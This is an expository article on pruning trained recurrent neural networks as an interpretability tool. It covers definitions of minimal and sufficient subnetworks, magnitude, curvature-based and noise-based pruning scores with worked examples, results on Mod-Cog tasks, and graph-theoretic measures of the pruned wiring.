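# Pruning trained recurrent neural networks to interpret their computations

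## Recurrent networks, pruning, and the meaning of "minimal" and "sufficient"

A recurrent neural network is a network of simple computing units that feed back into one another, so its state at one moment depends on its state the moment before. Engineers use these networks on sequences like text and time series, and neuroscientists train them on laboratory tasks as models of brain circuits. Training usually leaves a network with far more connections than its task needs. Pruning means removing connections, or whole units, while trying to preserve the network's behaviour. It was first used to make networks smaller and better at handling new data. Researchers also use it to interpret networks. They remove parts until only a small working core remains, then study the core for clues to how the network does its task. How far they can trust those clues depends on what "small" and "working" mean,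 and each word has several precise definitions that give different answers.

### The update rule and the wiring graph

The simplest recurrent network has n units. Their activities at time t form a vector x(t), an input vector u(t) arrives at each step, and the next state is

x(t+1) = f(W x(t) + U u(t) + b)

Here W is an n-by-n table of recurrent weights, U carries the input to the units, b gives each unit a constant bias, and f is a squashing function such as tanh that acts on each unit separately. A readout, y(t) = C x(t) + d, turns the state into an output. Training adjusts W, U, b, C and d. They then stay fixed, and the network's behavior over time comes from applying the same rule repeatedly.

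The entry of W in row i and column j is the strength of the connection from unit j to unit i, and a zero means no connection. Row i therefore holds the strengths of the connections to unit i from the other units. W represents a weighted directed graph. *Iterative pruning in second-order recurrent neural networks* (Castellano, Fanelli and Pelillo, 1995) describes its networks in this form, as a set of units, a set of connections and a weight for each connection.

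Pruning removes connections from the graph with a mask M, a table of ones and zeros the same size as W. The entry-by-entry product M ⊙ W keeps only the connections marked with a one. *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle and Carbin, 2018) uses this notation for feedforward networks, where signals run only from input to output. The zeros normally have to stay zero during any later training. *Optimal Brain Damage* (Le Cun, Denker and Solla, 1989) defines deleting a parameter as setting it to zero and freezing it there. With 100 units, W has 10,000 entries, so a mask that keeps 500 of them gives a sparsity of 95%.

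Some properties are visible in the graph without running the network. A non-zero entry on the diagonal of W is a loop from a unit to itself. If some numbering of the units puts every non-zero entry on the same side of the diagonal, the graph has no loops, and the effect of any input disappears within n steps. *Pruning Increases Orderedness in Recurrent Computation* (2025) looks for a stricter pattern, rectangular blocks of weights above the diagonal, which a network would have if it imitated an ordinary layered one. None of the training and pruning methods in the paper produced such blocks.

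### Attractors

A recurrent network's long-run behavior depends largely on its attractors, the states or sets of states towards which its activity settles. For example, a single unit with no input that follows the rule x(t+1) = tanh(2x(t)) settles at about 0.96 from any positive start and at about −0.96 from any negative start. These two fixed points let the unit store one bit, because a brief positive or negative pulse sets the sign of the activity, which then persists. If the weight is −2 instead of 2, the activity settles into a cycle, flipping sign at every step, and if it is 0.5, the activity fades to zero, although the wiring is the same in all three cases. Networks of several units can also have chaotic attractors, on which the activity stays bounded but never repeats, and nearby states move apart exponentially.

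### One weight, many uses

To follow a computation through time, researchers often draw an unrolled version of the network, with a copy of every unit for each time step and an arrow from unit j at step t to unit i at step t+1 wherever W has a connection from j to i. All arrows point forward in time, so the unrolled graph has no loops. Each recurrent connection appears once per step, or 50 times in a run of 50 steps.

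Setting that one weight to zero deletes all 50 arrows, but in the unrolled graph one can cut the arrow at step 10 and keep the arrow at step 11. Suppose a pulse sets the bit-storing unit at step 1 and the readout matters only at step 30. The 29 arrows in between all carry the bit, and cutting any one of them loses it. The remaining 21 do nothing useful. A mask on W cannot remove only those 21, because it keeps or removes the loop at every step. A circuit in the unrolled graph (a subnetwork proposed as the part that carries out a behaviour) can therefore be sparser than any pruned version of the network, but no fixed set of recurrent weights would reproduce it. The survival of a connection in a pruned network also does not show when that connection matters.

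Shared weights cause the same counting problem outside recurrent networks. Le Cun and colleagues tested their method on a network that recognized handwritten digits. In that network, 2,578 parameters controlled about 100,000 connections, so the researchers measured its size in parameters.

### Sufficient, necessary, irreducible

Now put two bit-storing units side by side and let the readout add them:

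x₁(t+1) = tanh(2x₁(t) + 3u(t))
x₂(t+1) = tanh(2x₂(t) + 3u(t))
y(t) = x₁(t) + x₂(t)

A pulse of +1 or −1 arrives, the input stops, and some time later the sign of y should match the sign of the pulse. Both units settle near 0.96 or both near −0.96, so y is about 1.9 or −1.9. The only recurrent connections are the two self-loops.

A subnetwork is sufficient if it performs the task to a stated standard with the rest of the network removed. With the loop on unit 2 deleted, that unit becomes inactive one step after the pulse. The output drops to about 0.96 in size but keeps the right sign, so the loop on unit 1 is sufficient. By symmetry, so is the loop on unit 2. A part is necessary if removing it from the full network destroys the behaviour. Neither loop is necessary here, because the network still works when only one of them is removed. A sufficient subnetwork is irreducible if removing any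 further connection makes it fail. This network contains two irreducible subnetworks, which share no recurrent connections.

A researcher who pruned this network would end up with one unit or the other, perhaps only because of the order in which the procedure tried them, and might well report having found the memory circuit. The unit does store the bit. But the original network does not depend on it, and a colleague who silenced the units one at a time would conclude that no unit matters. Neither experiment contains a mistake. They answer different questions. (How often large trained networks contain such alternatives is an empirical matter.)

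### What a claim of minimality leaves open

Even for these two units, the minimal network depends on the details of the test. Anyone who calls a subnetwork minimal has chosen, often without saying so, a standard of behaviour, a set of test inputs, a policy on retraining, a replacement for whatever was cut, and a method of searching for the subnetwork.

Which parts count as necessary depends on how closely the pruned network must match the original. If y must stay within 0.1 of its original value, both loops are necessary, because deleting either one halves the output. Mozer and Smolensky (1988) relaxed the standard in *Skeletonization*, writing that, for the purpose of understanding, one may prefer a simple network that is right on 95% of cases to a complex one that is right on all of them. One of their networks used one hidden unit for a rule and another for its exception. Removing the exception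 unit leaves a network that follows a single simple rule and gets 15 of the 16 possible inputs right. Castellano and colleagues left the stopping point of their procedure "purposely undefined" so that users could set their own.

The test inputs matter as much. If every trial reads the bit one step after the pulse, the task needs no memory, and pruning can remove both loops. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) show in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* that a circuit in a vision network can match the full network on sampled inputs but fail when those inputs change slightly. They therefore require the two to agree, within a tolerance, throughout a continuous region around each input, and use verification software to prove it.

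Retraining changes the question from whether the surviving weights perform the task to whether the surviving connections can be trained to perform it, which can be a much easier test to pass. Under the strict standard one loop was not enough, but it is enough again if training may double the readout weight on the surviving unit. In *Phase Transitions in Neural Networks Pruning*, Pesce, He and Caldarelli (2026) repeatedly removed weak connections from deep networks and retrained the rest. They could remove up to 98% of the connections with little loss before performance collapsed sharply.

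Retraining can't repair every cut, though. In *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, Hassibi and Stork (1992) trained a nine-weight network on XOR, the function that is on when exactly one of two inputs is on. Two earlier pruning methods each deleted a weight that the network needed to solve the problem, however much it was retrained. Even when retraining succeeds, the result can depend on the starting weights as well as the mask. Frankle and Carbin found that their pruned networks trained far worse from fresh random weights than from the original starting weights.

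The result of pruning also depends on what value replaces a removed part. Deleting unit 2 fixes its activity at zero, a value it never takes once a pulse has arrived. If unit 2 is instead frozen at 0.96, its value on a positive trial, the output is 1.9 for a positive bit and 0 for a negative one, and unit 1 no longer passes the test. Hadad and colleagues discuss using zeros, average values and values sampled from other inputs, and note the criticism that zero is arbitrary and may lie outside the range of values that occurred in training. They set a stricter requirement, that the circuit must still work under every combination of values that the removed parts could take over a region of inputs.

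Testing every subnetwork is usually infeasible, since a network with only 100 connections has about 10³⁰ of them. Le Cun and colleagues called the search for the least harmful set of deletions "practically insoluble in the general case". Practical methods therefore remove a little at a time, and their results can be minimal only in a weak sense. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four grades of minimality using a toy circuit of six components. Given two binary inputs a and b, the components output b, a, a, a⊕b, a⊕b and a constant 0, where ⊕ is XOR. The circuit combines all six outputs by XOR, and since equal terms cancel in pairs, the result is b.

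| Grade | Requirement on a sufficient circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | At least one component whose removal causes failure | All but the constant 0 |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component causes failure | b, a, a |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components causes failure | a, a⊕b |
| Cardinally minimal | No sufficient circuit has fewer components | b |

"Irreducible" corresponds to the locally minimal grade, and the toy circuit shows that a locally minimal circuit can be much larger than necessary. A procedure that removes one component at a time, in any order, deletes the constant and then stops at five components because removing any one of them would spoil the output, even though one component would have been enough. The same can happen in a recurrent network. If two units push the readout by +5 and −5, removing either one alone shifts the readout,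 but removing both leaves it unchanged.

### Early work, and why small was supposed to mean readable

The first pruning papers addressed the practical question of how large a network a problem needs. Sietsma and Dow (1988), in *Neural Net Pruning*, proposed training a network larger than necessary and then cutting it down, and remarked that this also gives some insight into how the network works. Mozer and Smolensky made understanding one of their main aims. They complained that all one sees on opening up a network is "a big pile of goo". Their procedure was to train a network, remove the unit with the least estimated effect on performance, and repeat. In one test, the network had to tell eastbound from westbound trains using seven features, although either of two pairs of features was enough. Trimming left one of those pairs in all 100 runs, whereas random removal would have done so 9.5%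 of the time.

Le Cun and colleagues pruned and retrained their digit-recognition network, removing about 60% of its parameters with almost no loss in performance. Hassibi and Stork cut a network for a benchmark built on logical rules to 14 weights and kept the perfect score that an earlier network had reached with 58. They judged the pruned network simple enough that one could recover the rules from it, and used this to answer the criticism that neural networks are unintelligible.

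Two ideas lay behind the hope. The first is that a person can trace a computation through 14 weights but not through 18,000. The second is that a short description that still fits the data has probably captured its regularities and left out the accidental details, which is how Le Cun and colleagues explained why small networks should generalize. But this second argument is about the task, and it gives no reason to think that the small network works the way the large one did.

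Giles and Omlin (1994) brought pruning to recurrent networks in *Pruning recurrent neural networks for improved generalization performance*. They trained a fully recurrent network to accept or reject strings according to a regular grammar, a set of rules that a machine with finitely many states can check, then pruned and retrained it. On two grammars, with 10 and 8 states, pruning significantly improved performance on new strings. Further simulations suggested that pruning could work better than weight decay, a method that shrinks weights during training. In a workshop paper of the same title, Omlin and Giles (1994) added a machine with 64 states and again found pruning generally better. *Improved Generalization in Recurrent Neural Networks Using the Tangent Plane Algorithm*, a later paper, links the advantage to cases where the starting weights were already close to a solution.

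Giles and Omlin also extracted rules from their networks by dividing the space of network states into regions, treating each region as one state of a finite machine, and recording which region follows which. The rules from pruned networks agreed better with the true grammar, which helps if the goal is to find the grammar. But if the pruned network follows the grammar more closely than the original did, then pruning and retraining have changed the computation, and the extracted rules may not describe how the original network worked.

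Pedersen and Hansen (1994), in *Recurrent Networks*, came closer to inferring a mechanism from the remaining connections. They trained a network with four hidden units to predict sunspot numbers from the four most recent values, then pruned it with Hassibi and Stork's method. Pruning removed three of the four inputs, so the network had to keep information about past values in its own state. A single test pulse produced a response that lasted about 12 steps, roughly the period of the sunspot series. They called the pruning results tentative, and the results come from one network trained on one series.

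A year later, Castellano and colleagues still knew of no attempt to prune recurrent networks before Giles and Omlin's, except their own. On a very simple language, strings made only of ones, they cut networks from 12 hidden units to 4 without doing worse on new strings. Networks that began training with 5 or 3 hidden units did not learn the task within 500 passes through the data, so pruning can reach sizes well below those at which training succeeds.

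Pruning has also improved generalization in larger systems. Shlizerman (2025) reports pruned recurrent language models that outperform their unpruned counterparts. Choosing what to prune has proved harder. In *One-Shot Pruning of Recurrent Neural Networks by Jacobian Spectrum Evaluation*, Zhang and Stadie (2019) found that then-recent techniques that worked well on feedforward networks typically left recurrent networks performing worse than random pruning did.

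## Choosing which connections to remove: weight size, loss curvature and correlated noise

The contribution of a connection can be measured directly by deleting it, running the network and measuring the damage. A network of 512 units without self-loops would need 261,632 separate tests, and the results would not show what happens when many connections are removed at once. Pruning methods therefore estimate the damage by computing an importance score for each connection from the trained network, and they favour connections with high scores. Some scores use only the size of the weight, some use the curvature of the training loss, and some use how units fluctuate together when the network receives noise. The choice of score determines which connections are left to study. Some methods also change the weights they keep, which matters just as much for interpretation.

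### Weight size

Magnitude pruning scores the connection from unit j to unit i by |wᵢⱼ|, the absolute value of its weight. To reach 80% sparsity, it sets the 80% of weights with the smallest absolute values to zero. The method needs no data or derivatives. Le Cun and colleagues considered it a reasonable first strategy because, other things being equal, small weights matter least.

A small weight can often matter more than a large one. A weight of 0.1 from a unit that swings between −1 and 1 moves its target ten times as far as a weight of 1 from a unit whose activity stays within 0.01 of zero. Removing weak connections can also break a loop that holds a memory. Take two tanh units, each with a self-loop of 0.9 and a connection of 0.2 to the other. When both are active at the same level, each receives 1.1 times its own activity, which is enough to hold a stored bit at about 0.5 or −0.5. Magnitude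 pruning removes the two connections between the units first. Each unit then receives only 0.9 times its own activity, and the memory fades to zero. Many weak connections can also carry out a computation together, as in low-rank networks.

### Loss curvature

Optimal Brain Damage, the method of Le Cun and colleagues, estimates how much the training loss E would rise if a weight went to zero. Small changes δuᵢ to the weights uᵢ change the loss by

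δE = Σᵢ gᵢ δuᵢ + ½ Σᵢ hᵢᵢ δuᵢ² + ½ Σᵢ≠ⱼ hᵢⱼ δuᵢ δuⱼ + higher-order terms

Here gᵢ is the slope of the loss with respect to weight i, and the second derivatives hᵢⱼ, which measure curvature, form the Hessian matrix H. Le Cun and colleagues kept only the terms in hᵢᵢ. They dropped the slopes because a fully trained network sits at a minimum, where the slopes are zero. They dropped the cross terms by assuming that the damage from several deletions is the sum of the separate damages, and the higher-order terms by assuming that the loss is nearly quadratic. Deleting weight k means δuₖ = −uₖ, so its score is

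sₖ = hₖₖ uₖ² / 2

A large weight in a flat direction of the loss can therefore score lower than a small weight in a steep one. On the digit-recognition network, deleting parameters in this order raised the loss much less than deleting them by magnitude. The predicted rise matched the measured rise until about 30% of the parameters were gone, then diverged from it, partly because the neglected cross terms mattered more.

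Hassibi and Stork found large cross terms in every problem they examined. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon (OBS), keeps the full Hessian and lets the other weights move to make up for the loss of the deleted one. Among all weight changes δw that bring weight q to zero, it finds the one that minimizes ½ δwᵀHδw. The solution gives the loss increase and the compensating change:

L_q = w_q² / (2 [H⁻¹]_qq)

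δw = −(w_q / [H⁻¹]_qq) H⁻¹e_q

The vector e_q has a one in position q and zeros elsewhere, so H⁻¹e_q is column q of the inverse Hessian. The procedure deletes the weight with the smallest L_q, changes all the others by δw, recomputes the inverse and repeats until the next deletion would increase the loss too much. If H is diagonal, L_q reduces to the score of Optimal Brain Damage. If the diagonal entries of H are also equal, L_q ranks the weights by magnitude.

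Suppose a unit receives two signals of variance 1 and correlation 0.9, each through a weight of 1, and the loss is half the mean squared change in the unit's total input. H then has ones on the diagonal and 0.9 off it. Optimal Brain Damage predicts a loss of 0.5 from deleting either weight. OBS predicts only 0.095, because it raises the remaining weight from 1 to 1.9 so that the remaining signal replaces most of the missing one. In the XOR network, where magnitude pruning and Optimal Brain Damage each removed a weight the network needed, OBS removed an unnecessary weight and adjusted the rest to reach zero error without retraining. The older methods also chose correctly from some other starting weights, but only OBS did so every time.

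Curvature is harder to use in a recurrent network because each weight acts at every time step. Suppose a linear unit holds the value 1 for 30 steps through a self-loop of weight w = 1, and the loss is half the squared error in the final value. The final value is w³⁰, and the curvature of the loss at w = 1 is 900. Le Cun and colleagues handled a shared weight by adding the curvatures of its separate uses. That gives only 30 here, because it ignores how each use multiplies the effect of the next. The quadratic approximation predicts that deleting the loop raises the loss by half the curvature, which is 450 with the full curvature and 15 with the sum. The true loss is 0.5, because the final value drops from 1 to 0. Even with the full curvature, the approximation is accurate only for tiny changes in w.

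Pedersen and Hansen computed a recurrent Hessian by carrying derivatives forward in time, because a weight's effect on the state at step t depends on its effect at step t − 1. The exact calculation took a lot of computation, so they left out the second derivatives of the network's output. They judged this safe once they had applied weight decay, which also smoothed the loss as a function of a single weight. *Optimal Brain Apoptosis* (2025) presents a second-order method for feedforward networks and transformers but still leaves recurrent networks to future research, because their Hessian is harder to compute.

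*SparseSSM* (Tuo and Wang, 2025) adapts OBS to Mamba, a language model that carries information forward in a recurrent state. Each component of that state feeds back only into itself, which makes the problem easier because the method needs no compensating changes. At each time step, the method multiplies the square of each stored parameter by the squared activity of its state component and marks the parameters with the lowest products as candidates. It then prunes the parameters marked most often over the whole sequence. Tuo and Wang removed half of these parameters from a 370-million-parameter model without fine-tuning and saw no loss on most of the tasks they tested. However, pruning a parameter leaves its component's memory in place, because Mamba stores the logarithm of each decay rate and setting that logarithm to zero sets the rate to one.

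Another shortcut is to preserve the output of a single layer instead of the training loss. *OBS-Diff* (2025) describes this layer-wise form of OBS, in which the Hessian comes directly from the layer's inputs and each row of the weight matrix becomes a separate problem. Senthil and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Effective pruning of task-trained recurrent neural networks using noisy fluctuations*, carried it over to recurrent networks by treating one update step as a layer whose inputs are the activities of the units. They call the result recurrent OBS. It accounts for correlated inputs, as in the example of the two signals, but measures error over one step only. An error that returns through a loop and grows does not enter the score. (Geometric pruning scores connections by their effect on long-run dynamics instead.)

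### Correlated noise

In *Using noise to probe recurrent neural network structure and prune synapses*, Moore and Chaudhuri (2020) asked how a brain could tell which synapses are redundant, since a synapse has no access to a training loss or an inverse Hessian. They proposed that random fluctuations in activity carry the necessary information, and built a rule called noise-prune on this idea.

The rule first feeds independent noise to every unit and records the covariance matrix C of the activities. The entry Cᵢᵢ is the variance of unit i, and Cᵢⱼ is the covariance of units i and j. Each connection then gets a retention probability:

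pᵢⱼ = K wᵢⱼ (Cᵢᵢ + Cⱼⱼ − 2Cᵢⱼ) if wᵢⱼ > 0 (excitatory)

pᵢⱼ = K |wᵢⱼ| (Cᵢᵢ + Cⱼⱼ + 2Cᵢⱼ) if wᵢⱼ < 0 (inhibitory)

The constant K sets how many connections survive on average, and any probability above 1 counts as 1. For an excitatory connection, the bracketed term is the variance of the difference between the two units' activities, which is small when they rise and fall together. Such units probably influence each other through other routes or share inputs, so the direct connection adds little. Inhibition tends to push activities apart, so for an inhibitory connection the bracketed term is the variance of their sum.

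The rule then keeps each connection with probability pᵢⱼ, independently of the others, and divides the weights of those it keeps by pᵢⱼ. Each connection's new weight is therefore wᵢⱼ/pᵢⱼ with probability pᵢⱼ and zero otherwise, so its expected value is the original weight wᵢⱼ.

Suppose two excitatory connections each have weight 0.5 and join units of variance 1, and K = 0.5. The first joins units with covariance 0.9, so its retention probability is 0.5 × 0.5 × (2 − 1.8) = 0.05. The second joins units with covariance 0.1, so its retention probability is 0.45. If a connection survives, its weight is divided by its retention probability, so the first weight would become 0.5/0.05 = 10 and the second about 1.1.

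Suppose a unit receives 20 connections like the first. On average one survives, with a weight of 10, which equals the total weight of the original 20. But all 20 disappear in about 36% of draws, and two or more survive in about 26%.

Moore and Chaudhuri proved a strong guarantee for a restricted class of networks. The network must be linear, or rectified-linear (units pass on positive input and output zero otherwise). Its connections must be symmetric, with the same weight in both directions. And it must be diagonally dominant, which means that each unit's own leak, the rate at which its activity decays, is at least as large as the summed absolute weights of its connections. Write A for the matrix that combines leaks and connections. With high probability, the pruned matrix then satisfies

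|xᵀ(A_sparse − A)x| ≤ ε |xᵀAx| for every activity pattern x

so every eigenvalue of A, and with it every timescale of a linear network, changes by at most a fraction ε. The proof uses the fact that in a symmetric network driven by noise, C is proportional to the inverse of A. The covariance of two units therefore reflects all the paths between them, even though each covariance involves only two units.

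About 4N ln N/ε² connections are enough for a network of N units, counting each symmetric pair once. A dense network has about N²/2 pairs, so the fraction it must keep shrinks towards zero as N grows. But the bound is loose for networks of the size used in neuroscience models. With 512 units and ε = 0.1, the bound is about 1.3 million connections, ten times as many as a dense network has.

Trained recurrent networks are rarely symmetric and rarely diagonally dominant. Moore and Chaudhuri tested noise-prune on non-symmetric random networks with clusters of densely connected units. It preserved the networks' responses to inputs much better than a similar random draw based on weight alone. These networks performed no task, so the result does not show whether noise-prune preserves a computation.

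### A test on trained networks

Senthil and Chaudhuri tested this on eight tasks from a collection called Mod-Cog. In *Winning the lottery with neural connectivity constraints*, Khona, Chandra and colleagues (2022) had shown that a network can learn an older, widely used set of 20 cognitive tasks with only self-loops and no connections between units. Pruning a network trained on those tasks therefore reveals little about recurrent wiring. Khona and colleagues built Mod-Cog to require more, and the eight tasks combine demands like holding a stimulus in memory, choosing between stimuli by context, estimating an interval and producing a sequence of responses.

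For each task, Senthil and Chaudhuri trained three networks of 512 tanh units. They removed between 10% and 80% of the recurrent connections in one step and tested the networks without retraining. Their main measure, task retention, is the pruned network's accuracy divided by the original's. Noise-prune's task retention, averaged over the pruning range, was 0.862. This was 0.174 higher than magnitude pruning, 0.063 higher than recurrent OBS and 0.769 higher than random pruning. Noise-prune did better than magnitude and random pruning on all eight tasks and better than recurrent OBS on seven.

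The differences appear mainly at high sparsity. The table gives accuracy rescaled so that 0 is chance and 1 is the unpruned network's accuracy, averaged over tasks.

| Method | 50% removed | 60% removed | 80% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.050 | −0.041 | −0.042 |
| Magnitude | 0.721 | 0.353 | −0.015 |
| Noise-prune scores, no sampling or rescaling | 0.862 | 0.538 | 0.052 |
| Recurrent OBS | 0.923 | 0.695 | 0.042 |
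| Magnitude with sampling and rescaling | 0.925 | 0.796 | 0.312 |
| Noise-prune | 0.936 | 0.810 | 0.314 |
| Noise-prune with capped rescaling | 0.957 | 0.875 | 0.357 |

At 80% pruning, noise-prune still beats the other methods on every task, but the pruned network has lost about two-thirds of the original's above-chance accuracy, so it represents the original poorly. Some of the errors are in timing, since a pruned network can produce the right sequence too early or too late. Senthil and Chaudhuri computed the Hessian for recurrent OBS once and removed all the connections together, whereas Hassibi and Stork recomputed theirs after every deletion. Senthil and Chaudhuri acknowledge that recurrent OBS might do better with repeated updates.

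They then tested the parts of the rule separately. Keeping the connections with the highest noise-based scores, with weights unchanged, gave an average retention 0.060 above magnitude pruning and 0.114 below full noise-prune. Adding sampling and rescaling to magnitude pruning raised its retention by 0.168, to within 0.006 of noise-prune, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of noise-prune's advantage over ordinary magnitude pruning therefore comes from sampling and rescaling, and comparatively little from the correlations.

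In the same study, random pruning alone left accuracy near chance, which Senthil and Chaudhuri took to confirm that recurrent connections cannot be removed indiscriminately. But in a control that also scaled up the remaining connections to compensate, average retention was about 0.65, not far below the 0.689 of ordinary magnitude pruning. The drop in accuracy therefore seems to have come more from losing total recurrent input than from losing particular connections.

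Scaling up the surviving weights does not make every pruning method work. When Senthil and Chaudhuri multiplied all the survivors of magnitude pruning by a common factor, retention fell to 0.352 or 0.081, depending on the factor. Adjusting each unit's incoming or outgoing weights separately did no better than 0.352. This is probably because magnitude pruning always keeps the strong connections, so a common factor inflates them without restoring the pattern of the weak ones. Dividing each survivor by its own probability of being kept makes the average over many draws equal to the original matrix, but the method can still fail if single draws stray too far from that average. When they shuffled the noise-prune probabilities among connections, some strong connections got tiny probabilities and therefore huge multipliers, and retention was 0.342.

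Ordinary noise-prune also produces very large multipliers. At 70% sparsity the median multiplier was 2.3, but the largest in each network averaged 872. Weights that large can make a network unstable, so Senthil and Chaudhuri capped the multiplier at 3.7. In the worked example, the connection of weight 0.5 would then survive with a weight of 1.85 instead of 10. With the cap, the average over draws no longer equals the original matrix, but each draw stays closer to it. The cap raised average retention by 0.027, and the revised rule beat recurrent OBS on all eight tasks, by 0.090 on average. They chose 3.7 using the same networks on which they reported the gain, so the gain may be slightly overstated. However, a wide range of other caps also improved on the original rule, so the benefit of capping appears reliable.

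### What a surviving weight represents

Without retraining, magnitude pruning and Optimal Brain Damage leave every surviving connection at its original strength. OBS adjusts the surviving weights to compensate for each removal, which can in principle even turn an excitatory connection into an inhibitory one. Noise-prune keeps the signs of the surviving weights but changes their strengths, and which connections it keeps depends on chance.

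Running noise-prune twice on the same network produces two different wirings. For a connection with a retention probability of 0.45, the two runs agree on whether to keep it only about half the time. The probabilities are much more stable. When Senthil and Chaudhuri varied the noise amplitude from 0.75 to 1.5 times its standard value, the half of the connections with the highest probabilities stayed more than 95% the same. To describe the original network, it is therefore better to report these probabilities, or features that recur across many runs, than a loop or hub found in a single run.

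The strengths of the surviving connections are also easy to misread. As long as pᵢⱼ is below 1 and there is no cap, an excitatory survivor has weight 1/[K(Cᵢᵢ + Cⱼⱼ − 2Cᵢⱼ)], whatever its original weight was. Among connections that started out equally strong, the most redundant by noise-prune's measure become the strongest if they survive. In the worked example, the connection of weight 10 had only a 5% chance of being kept. Someone who assumed that the thickest lines in the pruned diagram were the most important connections would be picking out the most redundant ones. In the version of magnitude pruning with sampling and rescaling, nearly all survivors have the same absolute weight, so their strengths carry no information about the original.

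Senthil and Chaudhuri explain why sampling succeeds. When a set of connections is redundant but important as a group, sampling can keep a few members and strengthen them enough to replace the whole set. A rule with a fixed cutoff may delete the entire set because each member has a low score. But a strengthened connection also represents connections that were removed, so finding it shows only that the original network had some influence of that kind between those units, perhaps spread over many routes. It does not show that the original relied on that particular connection.

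The probabilities also don't single out connections that matter for the task. Senthil and Chaudhuri got almost the same retention (0.861) when they estimated the covariances from noise alone, with no task input. With task input and no noise, retention was lower, at 0.756. Noise-prune is designed to preserve the network's dynamics in general, including any that the task doesn't use.

### One cut or many

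All the results on the Mod-Cog tasks come from one-shot pruning, which removes the connections in a single step. Iterative pruning instead removes some connections, retrains the network, computes new scores and repeats. *Neural expressiveness for beyond importance model compression* (2025) recommends one-shot pruning for judging a score, because the outcome then does not depend on how well retraining repairs the damage. Senthil and Chaudhuri pruned once, without retraining, for the same reason, and expect iterative pruning to give higher accuracy.

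When the goal is the smallest working network, whether to prune all at once or in steps depends on how many connections must be removed. Janusz, Wojnar and colleagues (2025), in *One Shot vs. Iterative*, compared the two approaches on image classifiers and a small language model, none of them recurrent, and retrained in both cases. One cut followed by long retraining generally worked better up to about 80% sparsity, and repeated cuts worked better beyond that. Second-order scores suffered most from a single large cut. Janusz and colleagues suggest that such a cut changes the loss so much that the old Hessian no longer describes it. *Weight Sparsity Complements Activity Sparsity in Neuromorphic Language Models* (2024) tested recurrent language models and got its best results from training fully, then alternating magnitude pruning with a few passes of fine-tuning. However, in a follow-up to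 Optimal Brain Surgeon, Hassibi, Stork and colleagues warned that retraining a heavily pruned network may make it perform worse.

Retraining can also hide how much the original network depended on its connections. *Experiments on Properties of Hidden Structures of Sparse Neural Networks* (2021) applied repeated magnitude pruning to four kinds of recurrent network and found that, with retraining, simple tanh networks could lose about 80% of the weights between recurrent units without a significant drop in accuracy. *Investigating Sparsity in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024) reports the same figure for tanh networks. Without retraining, magnitude pruning at that sparsity had left the Mod-Cog networks at chance. The gap is very large, but some of it may come from differences between the tasks rather than from retraining.

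In both studies, the gated networks (LSTMs and GRUs) regained their original accuracy after losing all of these weights, and in the 2021 experiments they needed only a single pass of retraining. The simple networks never recovered. LSTMs and GRUs can carry information forward through their gates without using the weights between units, and retraining may have taught them to do the task that way. The recovery shows that these networks can do the task without the deleted weights, but not whether the original networks used them. It is therefore unclear whether studying a retrained network explains how the original worked.

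## Describing the remaining wiring as a graph

The mask that pruning leaves is a directed graph. Researchers apply many standard measures from graph theory to it in the hope of learning about the network's computation from its wiring. These measures are easy to calculate but hard to interpret, because many of them change whenever a graph loses connections, whatever the reason, and they ignore much of what determines a recurrent network's activity.

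### The measures on a four-unit graph

Suppose pruning leaves four units and four connections: 1→2, 2→3, 3→1 and 3→4. The first three connections form a loop, and the fourth leads from the loop to unit 4. Twelve connections between different units are possible, so the density (the fraction present) is 4/12, or about 0.33.

A unit's in-degree is the number of connections it receives, and its out-degree is the number it sends. Here every unit has an in-degree of 1, while the out-degrees of units 1 to 4 are 1, 1, 2 and 0.

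The distance from one unit to another is the number of connections on the shortest route that follows the arrows. The distance from unit 1 to unit 4 is 3, so a change in unit 1 needs at least three time steps to affect unit 4. The average path length is the mean distance over all ordered pairs of units. Nine of the 12 pairs have a route, and their distances average 1.67. The other three pairs start at unit 4, which has no route to any other unit. *Cooperative behaviour in complex systems* (2009) treats the distance between units with no route as infinite, which makes the average infinite. One can leave such pairs out or use global efficiency, the average of one divided by the distance, in which a missing route counts as zero. The global efficiency of this graph is 0.53.

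A strongly connected component is a maximal set of units that can all reach one another. This graph has two, {1, 2, 3} and {4}. Activity can circulate among units 1, 2 and 3, but unit 4 only receives it. Loops can be counted using powers of the mask M. Here the diagonal of M³ sums to 3 because the one three-unit loop is counted once from each of its units. For longer loops, this method also counts routes that pass through a unit twice.

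The clustering coefficient measures how often a unit's neighbours also connect to each other. *Superconducting Optoelectronic Neurons V* (2018) gives a common version for directed graphs:

Cᵢ = [(A + Aᵀ)³]ᵢᵢ / (2[dᵢ(dᵢ − 1) − 2bᵢ])

Here A is the table of connections, dᵢ is the in-degree plus the out-degree of unit i, and bᵢ is the number of its two-way connections. The formula divides the number of triangles that pass through the unit by the number its degree would allow. Units 1 and 2 each score 1/2, because the connection between each one's two neighbours could run in both directions but runs in only one. Unit 3 scores 1/6. Unit 4 has a single neighbour, so its score is 0/0. The average over the graph is 0.29 if that score counts as zero and 0.39 if unit 4 is left out. *Clustering in Complex Directed Networks* notes that the expected value in a random graph equals the density, which is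 0.33 here, so whether this graph is more or less clustered than chance depends on how unit 4 is treated.

The formula also gives the same score to a loop (1→2→3→1) and to a triangle with a shortcut (1→2→3 and 1→3), although only the loop can return activity to its source. *Clustering in Complex Directed Networks* therefore splits the coefficient by type of triangle. Counting motifs, which are small patterns of connections among a few units, also separates the two. Three units can be connected in 13 patterns, not counting self-loops. The example contains a loop (units 1, 2 and 3), a chain (2→3→4) and a fork (3→1 and 3→4).

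Modularity measures how well a graph divides into groups with many connections inside them and few between them. For a given division of a directed graph with L connections, it is

Q = (1/L) Σ (aᵢⱼ − kᵢⁱⁿ kⱼᵒᵘᵗ / L), summed over pairs i, j in the same group

where aᵢⱼ is 1 if unit j connects to unit i, and the k's are degrees. The subtracted term is roughly the number of connections expected if the same degrees were joined at random. Separating the loop from unit 4 looks natural but scores exactly 0. The three loop units send all four connections and receive three of them, which is what chance predicts from their degrees. No other division does better. By contrast, two loops of three joined by a single connection score 0.37.

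Now delete 3→1, the connection that closes the loop, leaving the chain 1→2→3→4.

| Measure | With 3→1 | Without 3→1 |
|---|---|---|
| Density | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Average path length, reachable pairs only | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| Global efficiency | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| Units in largest strongly connected component | 3 | 1 |
| Loops | 1 | 0 |
| Average clustering, unit 4 counted as zero | 0.29 | 0 |
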